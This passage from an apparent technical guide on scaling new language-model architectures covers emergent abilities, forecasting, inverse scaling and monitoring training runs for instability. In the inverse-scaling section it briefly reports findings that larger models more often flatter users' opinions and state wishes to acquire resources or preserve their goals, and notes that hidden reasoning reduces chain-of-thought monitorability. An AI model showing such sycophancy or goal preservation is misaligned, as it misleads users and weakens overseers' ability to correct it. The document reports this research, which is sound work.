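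Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores stayed near chance. They had also noted that this does not explain the jumps on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get wrong, or predict when a jump will come. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* reports that Lu and colleagues are also sceptical, and attribute the apparent new abilities to a combination of learning from the prompt, memory and linguistic knowledge. The dispute is partly about definitions, and *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether an ability still counts as emergent if it grows smoothly under a finer score. Developers have to predict the jump under either definition, because a program with one wrong token may not run.

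### Thresholds that remain under smoother scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted benchmark scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained transformers with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested their checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. On eight, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam set C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese), all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, which stayed close to guessing on the same four benchmarks.

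Du and colleagues then scored MMLU and C-Eval with two smoother measures. The probability of the correct option stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options (lower is better), improved earlier. However, a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in its guesses. On questions with four options, a model that is always certain of a randomly chosen option averages 1.5, and one that gives each option a probability of 25% scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Du and colleagues found no score better than 0.75 before the threshold, so the earlier improvement was not a sign of knowledge.

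This is good evidence that the scoring method does not explain the jumps on the two exam sets. Smoother scores were not tried on GSM8K, where the answer has to match exactly, so Schaeffer and colleagues' argument could still apply there.

Some abilities also require a minimum depth. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers, much as an induction head needs two. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures change abruptly at once even in small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it is still contested whether emergent abilities appear suddenly.

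### Jumps that depend on the random seed

Most scaling curves have one training run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the runs split into a cluster that could add the longer numbers and a cluster that mostly could not. Picking one seed at each size could therefore produce either a smooth curve or a sudden jump.

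The first highly successful runs appeared in models with three layers. With more layers, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped later, once successes outnumbered failures. A developer who saw only the typical run would have overestimated the model size the task requires. The runs still formed two clusters, successes and failures, when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

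They found a similar split in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. For each mixture of training data, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights 80 times, each time continuing training on news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the scores of the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two clusters, while the 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around chance or better. The lower cluster scored near 0% because its models failed to give a valid option, and the upper cluster began at 25%, which is chance, so the split mainly reflects whether the models had learned the answer format rather than how much they knew. The runs also shared most of their pretrained weights, so full pretraining runs might vary more or less.

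If 30% of seeds succeed at some size, there is a 34% chance that three runs all fail, and a developer needs nine runs for a 95% chance of at least one success. The looped models of Kohli and colleagues, which solved longer chains on some seeds but not on others, may be another case. Developers normally train the full-size model with only one seed, so if one in ten runs at the largest test size lacks an ability, they have to allow for the full-size run lacking it too.

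### How well forecasts work

If a finer score improves smoothly, a developer can forecast it and convert the forecast into an exact-match score. Let ℓ be the average loss per token on the correct answer. Under the independence assumption, the chance of getting 20 tokens right is e^(−20ℓ). Suppose ℓ is 0.22 at 1 billion parameters and 0.11 at 10 billion, giving exact-match scores of 1% and 11%. If ℓ halves again at 100 billion, the score will be 33%. A straight line through the first two scores would have predicted 21%.

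A model's score on a multiple-choice test also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. If the probability of the right answer rises from 0.001 to 0.01 while that of a wrong answer rises from 0.002 to 0.02, the loss on the right answer improves sharply, but the model still chooses the wrong answer. Developers should therefore record the probability of every option.

A more general method has two steps. The developer predicts the full-size model's loss from a scaling law, then reads the test score from a curve fitted to smaller models. One common curve is

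score = a × e^(cL) + b,

where L is the loss on a validation text and a, b and c come from the fit. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often this kind of relation holds in 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, varied too much, showed no trend or jumped.

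That 39% comes from one set of experiments and may not be typical. When Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten of the tasks with results from a second project, three followed different patterns in the two projects. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the first project, which gave fewer answer choices, but followed a clean curve in the second. BoolQ showed no trend in the second project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the apparently unpredictable tasks might therefore become predictable with a wider range of models or a different test format.

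The comparison also depends on which text is used to measure the loss. At the same loss on C4, a collection of web text, models trained on the RedPajama dataset did better than models trained on C4 at CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. When the researchers measured the loss on computer code instead, the models trained on C4 did better. Training both designs on the same data avoids part of this problem, but the developer should also check whether the result holds on a second validation text.

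A threshold in loss also makes the forecast sensitive to small errors in predicted loss. The 2.2 threshold and the scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues illustrate this, although they come from different data. With 20 training tokens per parameter, a model reaches a loss of 2.2 at about 5.7 billion parameters. A new design whose loss is 0.05 higher than predicted at every size needs about 8.5 billion parameters, and more than twice the compute, to reach the same loss.

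Fine-tuning can sometimes reveal an ability in models that don't yet show it without fine-tuning. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning on examples of a task let less capable models score above chance, and that more examples lowered the threshold further. They modelled how the threshold shifted and extrapolated to models without fine-tuning. On four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, they could in some cases predict whether a model with up to four times the compute would have the ability.

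If data grow in proportion to parameters, four times the compute allows only twice the parameters. In the test ladder described earlier, the full run takes more than 140 times as much compute as the rehearsal, far beyond the range of this method. The method is more useful for deciding whether the next test size is worth its cost. The developer should fine-tune the baseline on the same examples, because a new design might learn faster from fine-tuning without acquiring the ability any sooner in pretraining.

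### Results that get worse with size

Larger models can also do worse than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest launched in 2022, asked researchers for tasks that show this pattern, and *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes the 11 winners. In one, models had to finish a famous quotation with an unusual word. Larger models had memorised the quotation better and more often gave the familiar ending. In other tasks, the models answered an easier question than the one in the prompt or copied a misleading pattern from the examples.

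Several of these trends later reversed. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Wei, Kim and colleagues tested the 11 tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters, which had five times as much training compute as those in the contest. Scores still fell steadily on only four tasks, while on six they fell and then recovered. Their explanation is that medium-sized models learn to do an easier task that distracts from the real one, and only the largest models can ignore it. A developer who tests a design only up to a medium size could therefore reject one that would improve at a larger size.

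A U-shaped average can also arise without any model getting worse at the task. Zhao, Qin and colleagues found that average accuracy on a counting task fell over some ranges of size, while the accuracy of the successful runs kept rising. Suppose 60%, 40% and 80% of runs succeed at three increasing sizes, with successful runs scoring 50%, 60% and 90% and failed runs scoring zero. The averages are then 30%, 24% and 72%. The average dips at the middle size only because fewer runs succeed there, so retraining with other seeds could produce a good model of that size.

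Behaviour can also change with size, so a small model can be a poor guide to how a large one will behave. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) used language models to write 154 sets of test questions. Larger models more often repeated the user's stated opinion, a behaviour called sycophancy. At 52 billion parameters, more than 90% of answers to questions about philosophy and language research matched the user's view. Larger models were also more likely to state a wish to acquire resources or preserve their goals. These results come from one family of transformers from 2022, and later training methods may have changed the trend.

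### The claim that inverse scaling does not depend on architecture

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than those with at least 70 billion, by an average of 28.4 percentage points. Hakim calls the effect independent of architecture because it appeared in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. If larger models got worse at the same tasks in every architecture, developers could apply the transformer results directly to new architectures.

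All four model families are transformers, so the study cannot show what happens in recurrent, hybrid or looped models. Its evidence about size is also limited. The paper's text gives the number of large models as eleven, but its list contains only four with at least 70 billion parameters, all of them Llama models. A weakness specific to Llama would therefore look like an effect of size. Comparisons within a family are more informative. On the 115 problems, smaller Llama models scored 48–68% and the largest scored 41–54%.

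Even these comparisons are unreliable, because Hakim chose problems on which the small models did better and then measured how much better they did. Suppose the four large models and the 19 small ones on the list all had a 70% chance of answering any problem correctly, independently of each other. The small models would still lead by more than 5 points, the study's cut-off, on roughly 40% of problems, and their average lead on those would be about 25 points. Selection alone could produce a gap close to the one reported. A sounder study would choose the problems using one group of models and measure the gap in another.

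Hakim attributes the gap to large models writing too much. When prompts asked for short answers, accuracy on the selected problems rose from 40.2% to 66.5% in four larger models and fell by 3.1 points in three small ones. On the mathematics and science problems, the larger models overtook the small ones. But the problems were selected because large models failed them, so those models' scores would tend to rise under any new prompt. For multiple-choice questions, the short-answer prompt also told models to reply with a letter, which the ordinary prompt did not. The scoring program marked a response wrong if it could not find a letter.

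The study is still a reminder that one prompt may not suit models of every size. A developer who finds that a new design gets worse as it grows should repeat the test with several prompts and read some of the wrong answers before blaming the architecture.

### What transfers to a new design

The arithmetic of scoring applies to any model that writes its answers token by token, but most of the measured thresholds are harder to transfer to new architectures. Du and colleagues left mixture-of-experts and non-transformer models out of their study and caution that losses are not comparable across different training data. Lourie and colleagues, in their 2026 work on small-scale experiments, found that models with pre-norm and post-norm fell on the same curve of accuracy against loss when the training data were the same. But moving the normalisation is a small change compared with replacing attention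 with a fixed-size state.

| Finding in transformers | What a developer can reuse | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match scores rise late and steeply | Scores for each token, and larger test sets | Whether errors cluster in a few answers |
| Some exam scores rise only below a certain loss | Plots of score against loss, on fixed data | The loss at which the new design's scores rise |
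| Some tasks need a minimum depth | Tests at several depths | The smallest depth that works, or number of loops |
| Runs of one size split into successes and failures | Several seeds at each size | The share of successes at each size |
| Scores can fall and recover | Tests over a wide range of sizes | The direction of the trend, with several prompts |
| Sycophancy rises with size | The same test questions | The trend after both designs have had the same fine-tuning |

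The plot of accuracy against loss from the previous section can also help distinguish an ability that appears late from one that is missing. A new design that has not reached the baseline's threshold loss may only need more training or more parameters. A design that is well below that loss and still scores at chance on several seeds probably lacks something the task requires.

Behavioural tests may also reveal less about some new designs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) warns that models that reason in hidden states leave less written reasoning for developers to inspect.

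## Monitoring the full-size run and responding to trouble

The full-size run is larger and longer than any earlier test, so some faults appear only there. Nearly every team watches the training loss and the gradient norm, but both can look normal long after a fault has started.

### Why loss and gradient norm warn late

The loss measures only the final predictions. If one component slowly deteriorates, the others can compensate for a while, and the loss keeps falling. The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the squared gradients, so a change in one layer can have little effect on it. If 100 layers contribute equally and the gradient of one layer doubles, the norm rises by only 1.5%. The norm also reflects only the current step, so it may not reveal an error that earlier steps have already left in the weights.

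In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, HybridNorm's gradient norm was between 0.18 and 0.19 just before the model failed, the same as the stable baseline's. The norm did rise beforehand in two other designs. SSMax's norm climbed from 27 at about step 4,000 to 1,578 at step 5,600, 200 steps before it failed, and the norm of hyper-connections began rising about 3,300 steps before the end. A rising norm is therefore worth investigating, but a run with a normal norm can still fail.

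*K2-Horizon* (2026) used the gradient norm in the preceding steps to estimate the probability that a loss spike starts at a given step, taking into account recent spikes and restarts. The norm gave little warning, and rose so close to the spike that the rise may have been part of it. A fixed limit on the norm can also raise false alarms if the norm drifts, as it did in *K2-V2* (2025), where it rose gradually until halfway through training and then fell.

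In the 32-billion-parameter run at Marin, jumps in the size of the optimiser's updates always came before jumps in the gradient norm. The team began limiting any update whose size was more than two standard deviations above the average of the last 128 steps. This may have made the loss spikes milder, but it didn't stop them.

### Measuring a fault where it accumulates

*Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to design earlier warnings. The developer finds the internal state where a fault leaves a lasting effect, derives the pattern that effect should have, and measures that pattern in a quantity the component uses.

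Their first monitor is for the FlashAttention fault described earlier. Because its biased rounding keeps pushing the query weights in nearly the same direction, recent changes to the weights should become concentrated in a few directions. This concentration is hard to see in the weights themselves because they still contain their random starting values.

Attention scores depend on the query matrix W_q and the key matrix W_k only through the product W_qW_kᵀ. The monitor therefore measures how this product changes over a window of τ steps, such as 500:

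ΔF = (W_qW_kᵀ at step t) − (W_qW_kᵀ at step t − τ).

The singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of ΔF give its strength along different perpendicular directions. Huang and colleagues convert them to shares and calculate

p_i = σ_i²/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

S = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

S is the effective number of directions in which the product has changed. Four equal singular values give S = 4. If the values are 3, 1, 1 and 1, the first direction has a share of 0.75 and S falls to 2.3.

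The monitor needs an older copy of the query and key weights, but it doesn't have to build the full matrix ΔF. At a width of 4,000, skipping that step cuts the time for one calculation from 3.6 seconds to 0.12. For a model with 64 blocks of 40 heads each, a reading would take about five minutes on one processor, and the run's many processors can share the work.

### Router entropy

The second monitor is for mixture-of-experts routers. For each token, it takes the probabilities p_i that the router gives all the experts, before selecting a few, and calculates the entropy

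H = −Σ p_i ln p_i.

Entropy is highest when all experts are equally likely, which for four experts gives ln 4, or 1.39. Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 1.28, while 0.97, 0.02, 0.007 and 0.003 give 0.16. A router that picks two experts per token selects the same two in both cases, so a count of tokens per expert would not change. But in the second case, the layer's output comes almost entirely from one expert.

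Token counts can also look healthy when every token depends on a single expert, as long as different tokens depend on different experts. This shows up in the average entropy per token but not in the entropy of the average probabilities.

Some developers instead monitor how similar the experts' router weights are. Huang and colleagues point out that adding the same vector to every expert's weights can raise the similarity without changing the routing. In their survey of released models, two have the same entropy, 94.4% of the maximum, but similarities of 0 and 0.5.

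However, no single level of entropy separates healthy routers from faulty ones. In the same survey, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an entropy of about 49% of the maximum, and Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is a feature of the design or a side effect of training. The low figure may be partly due to how they measured it. They applied a softmax to every model's router scores, but *DeepSeek-V4* describes a router that uses √(ln(1 + eˢ)) for a score s. For scores of 10 and 5, the softmax gives the first expert 99% of the weight, while DeepSeek's function, scaled to sum to one, gives it 59%. A developer should calculate the entropy with the function the router uses.

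### The fault-injection experiment

Huang and colleagues tested both monitors on a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, and 128 experts per layer. They injected errors into the backward pass of attention by cutting the attention output and its gradient to two, one or no fraction bits, compared with seven in bf16. With no fraction bits, 1.9 becomes 1 and 3.9 becomes 2.

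| Fraction bits kept | Step at which the loss turned up | Step of the reading | S for the query-key product, compared with the healthy run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 19,000 | 15,000 | About 13% lower |
| 1 | About 36,000 | 35,000 | 25.8% lower |
| 2 | None reported | 35,000 | 9.9% lower |

These readings use a close approximation to ΔF that leaves out the product of the two weight changes. In the run with no fraction bits, the signal appeared about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise. When it appeared, the loss and gradient norm were still falling, and accuracy on the HellaSwag benchmark was still improving. The same measure applied to the attention weights themselves was only 3% lower than in the healthy run.

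Measuring the product helped most with the milder errors. With one fraction bit, S was 25.8% lower when the researchers measured changes to the product of the query and key weights, and 16.6% lower when they measured changes to the weights without multiplying them.

The two monitors also help locate a fault. In the run with no fraction bits, router entropy at step 15,000 differed from the healthy run by less than 0.6%. Turning off the router's balancing loss instead changed entropy by about 16% but the attention measure by less than 2%.

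Huang and colleagues tested router entropy as a monitor by varying the learning rate and batch size. With the balancing loss on, entropy fell early in training and then recovered in several runs, but at a learning rate of 0.05 it stayed low. At a learning rate of 0.01, it recovered with 384 sequences per batch but later fell much lower with 96 or 24. A dip in the first thousand steps is therefore weak evidence of a fault. Huang and colleagues do not report how many steps of warning router entropy gives.

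### How far the monitors reach

Huang and colleagues knew which fault to look for, because they derived the attention monitor from Qiu and Yao's analysis and then injected a much cruder version of the same kind of error. The experiment shows that the monitor can detect this fault before it shows up in the loss, but not that it would detect a fault in a component whose weaknesses nobody has analysed.

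The readings also have to be compared with those from a healthy run, because healthy weight changes can be concentrated in a few directions too. Developers rarely have a second full-size run, so they would have to use smaller healthy runs or the earlier history of the same run, and the paper tests neither. The paper also sets no alarm threshold, so it is unclear whether the 9.9% reduction with two fraction bits was an early warning or a harmless difference.

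The method is still useful where theoretical analysis has identified a weak point. In unconstrained hyper-connections, for example, the lasting effect would be in the mixing matrices, whose product is expected to grow, so a developer could measure the gain of that product. In a recurrent layer, a developer could track how many decay factors approach 0 or 1.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that experts could stop working even when the counts of tokens sent to them looked healthy. It also reports large activations in only a few experts, which an average over the layer could hide. Recording the output size of each expert would help developers detect both problems.

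### Responses and their costs

Rolling back means restarting from an earlier checkpoint and discarding the steps taken since. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model used about 34 million tokens per step, so going back 1,000 steps would discard about 6.4 × 10²¹ operations. That is nearly 16 times the compute of a 3-billion-parameter run in the Tencent study. A rollback also leaves the cause in place, so the spikes can return, as they did in DeepSeek-V4.

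Some loss spikes don't need a rollback. *K2-V2* reports letting training continue through a narrow spike but rolling back after a cluster of wide ones. Marin's working notes similarly describe many harmless spikes and then a small one after which the loss did not return to its previous level.

Skipping the batches around a spike has little downside, but it helps only if those batches are the problem. PaLM's developers found that training on the same batches from a different checkpoint caused no spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) distinguishes what triggers a spike from the instability that makes the model vulnerable. Skipping a batch removes the trigger but leaves the instability, so another batch may set off the next spike. Marin tried skipping the problematic step, but it didn't work.

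Lowering the learning rate slows learning in every part of the network, including the parts that were training well. It also usually lowers the loss immediately, which can make the fix look more successful than it is. When Marin switched to Muon, the loss was at first lower than before, partly because some learning rates were still warming up, but the run later diverged.

Clamping has the drawbacks described earlier, and is riskier partway through a run, when the network may have come to depend on extreme values.

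Changing the design mid-run can require little extra training if most of the weights remain useful. When Marin switched to normalised queries and keys, the model took only 200 to 300 steps to catch up. That was about 6.5 billion tokens according to the working notes, or 10 billion according to the later retrospective. Replacing attention altogether would probably take much longer, because fewer of the learned weights would remain useful.

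A change can also break something without visibly affecting the loss. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes enlarging a small model in stages to a mixture of experts with about 119 billion parameters. Several mistakes violated a condition the run depended on but still left a plausible loss or checkpoint. Before resuming, a developer should compare the old and new models on fixed text and directly check any property the change was supposed to preserve.

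### Anticipatory Routing

DeepSeek's developers thought that routing was making the outliers in V4's mixture-of-experts layers worse, so they based routing on older parameters. At step t, the network computes with its current parameters, θ_t, but chooses each token's experts with θ_{t−Δt}. If Δt were 100, for example, routing at step 5,000 would use the parameters from step 4,900.

Keeping two copies of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters would take a lot of memory. The training program therefore fetches the batch for step t early, at step t − Δt, uses the parameters from that earlier step to choose the experts, and stores the choices. The developers call this method Anticipatory Routing because it chooses the experts in advance. The extra pass over the data makes training about 20% slower.

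To avoid paying this cost all the time, they turn the method on only when needed:

1. A program detects a loss spike.
2. It rolls the run back a short way.
3. Training continues with delayed routing for a certain period.
4. Training returns to ordinary routing.

If delayed routing were active for 5% of training, it would add about 1% to the run's time, plus the time spent on the discarded steps. The developers say the total overhead was negligible and the model's performance did not get worse.

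They describe the method as breaking a vicious cycle between routing and outliers, but leave open why it works. Perhaps an outlier normally changes the router's choices almost immediately, and these choices then strengthen the outlier. If so, a delay would give the outlier time to fade. Testing this would require replaying the same spike with several values of Δt and recording the outliers each time.

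The description omits the values of Δt, the detection threshold, the length of the rollback and the period of delayed routing, so another team would have to find its own settings to use the method. It also omits how often the program turned the method on. Because DeepSeek also used SwiGLU clamping, the benefit of delayed routing alone is unclear. The trigger is a loss spike, so the method speeds up the response to a fault but does not detect the fault earlier.

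### Telling software faults from architectural ones

Before launching the main SmolLM3 run, Hugging Face tested its architectural changes in 3-billion-parameter runs on 100 billion tokens. During the main run, the loss fell smoothly and benchmark scores rose. The team discovered the fault only when it compared checkpoints with those of SmolLM2, an older 1.7-billion-parameter model, and found that SmolLM3 was doing worse than the smaller model had at the same point in training.

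The team had already tested the changes to the architecture and data, so it suspected the code that splits weight matrices between processors. It trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, small enough to run without splitting, once with that code and once without, keeping everything else the same. The split version had a higher loss and lower scores, which led the team to the repeated random seed described earlier. The team fixed the fault within a day of noticing the gap.

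The earlier 3-billion-parameter tests had used the same faulty code, and their results had seemed reasonable. A comparison between two designs can easily miss a fault that affects both, but comparing them with an older model trained with different software can reveal it.

The team had already dealt with a noisy loss curve that could have been mistaken for a sign of an unstable architecture. The noise came from a new data-loading program that read each document's passages in order, so one long, low-quality file could fill a whole batch. Shuffling the passages beforehand removed the noise.

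Marin ran into a similar fault late in its 32-billion-parameter run. Near step 190,000, the training loss moved to a different level and stayed there, but the validation loss did not change. A damaged model would normally do worse on both, so the team concluded that the training data had shifted. They traced the shift to a shuffling formula that grouped related documents together.

In the same phase, Marin's model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on GSM8K, which could have been mistaken for a missing ability. It did much better with a different prompt format. The team found that test questions in that format had leaked into the training data, which made the model worse at the usual format. They discarded this phase and repeated it with better shuffling and cleaner data. The discarded phase had used about 1.07 trillion tokens, a sixth as many as the finished model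 was trained on.

Marin's earlier loss spikes were different, because only normalising the queries and keys stopped them. This is good evidence that attention was involved, but the team also warmed up the learning rate again at that point. The team notes that Llama 3's developers appear to have trained much larger models without this normalisation, so better settings might also have worked.

*Reversible Foundations* reports that Shravan trained small adapter matrices alongside the main weights and periodically merged them in. This method worked in models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, but training diverged in the full-size run at 120 billion, and he finished the run without the merging step.

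### What to log and when to stop

A developer can choose most of the quantities to monitor before the run and measure their normal ranges in the rehearsal. The table lists a basic set for a new component.

| Quantity | How often | Reason to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Largest and median output in each layer | Every 100 steps | Finds local outliers |
| Size of the gradient and update for the component's own weights | Every step | Finds changes that the total hides |
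| Any value that the analysis on paper marked as able to grow | Every 100 steps | Tests the predicted weak point |
| Effective number of directions in recent weight changes | Every 500 steps | Finds accumulated bias |
| For routers, entropy per token, tokens per expert and output size per expert | Every 100 steps | Finds concentrated routing and dead experts |
| Loss on fixed text, with and without the component | Every checkpoint | Shows whether the network still uses it |
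| Ability tests, compared with an older or smaller model | Every checkpoint | Finds faults that the loss misses |
| Batch contents, random seeds and software version | Every step or change | Allows an exact replay |

Reading ten quantities in each of 60 layers 2,000 times produces 1.2 million readings. If each reading has a 1 in 10,000 chance of looking abnormal in a healthy run, the developer would get about 120 false alarms. An alarm should therefore require several abnormal readings in a row, or abnormal readings in two related quantities.

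Before the run starts, when there is less pressure to keep going, the developer should also write down the rules for responding to problems. The numbers below are starting points to adjust after the rehearsal.

1. Count a loss spike when the loss exceeds its recent median by five times its usual variation. *K2-Horizon* uses this threshold, with a median over the last 1% of the planned run. Continue if the loss returns to its earlier trend within 500 steps, and otherwise roll back.
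2. If a spike returns after a rollback, replay the same batches from an earlier checkpoint and in a more precise number format. Do not roll back a third time without changing something.
3. Act on a growing internal value before it reaches the level that caused damage in the small stress tests. An attention logit of 100 that doubles every 50,000 steps will reach 1,000 after about 166,000 steps, so the developer can calculate the time left.
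4. Pause the run if the validation loss leaves the range predicted from smaller runs at two checkpoints in a row, or if the model falls behind a smaller one at the same number of tokens. Check the software and data before changing the architecture.
5. Choose the first remedy in advance and test it on the rehearsal model, including the switch partway through training.
6. Set a limit on the compute spent on recovery, such as 2% of the run. When the run reaches it, stop and choose between changing the design and returning to the baseline.
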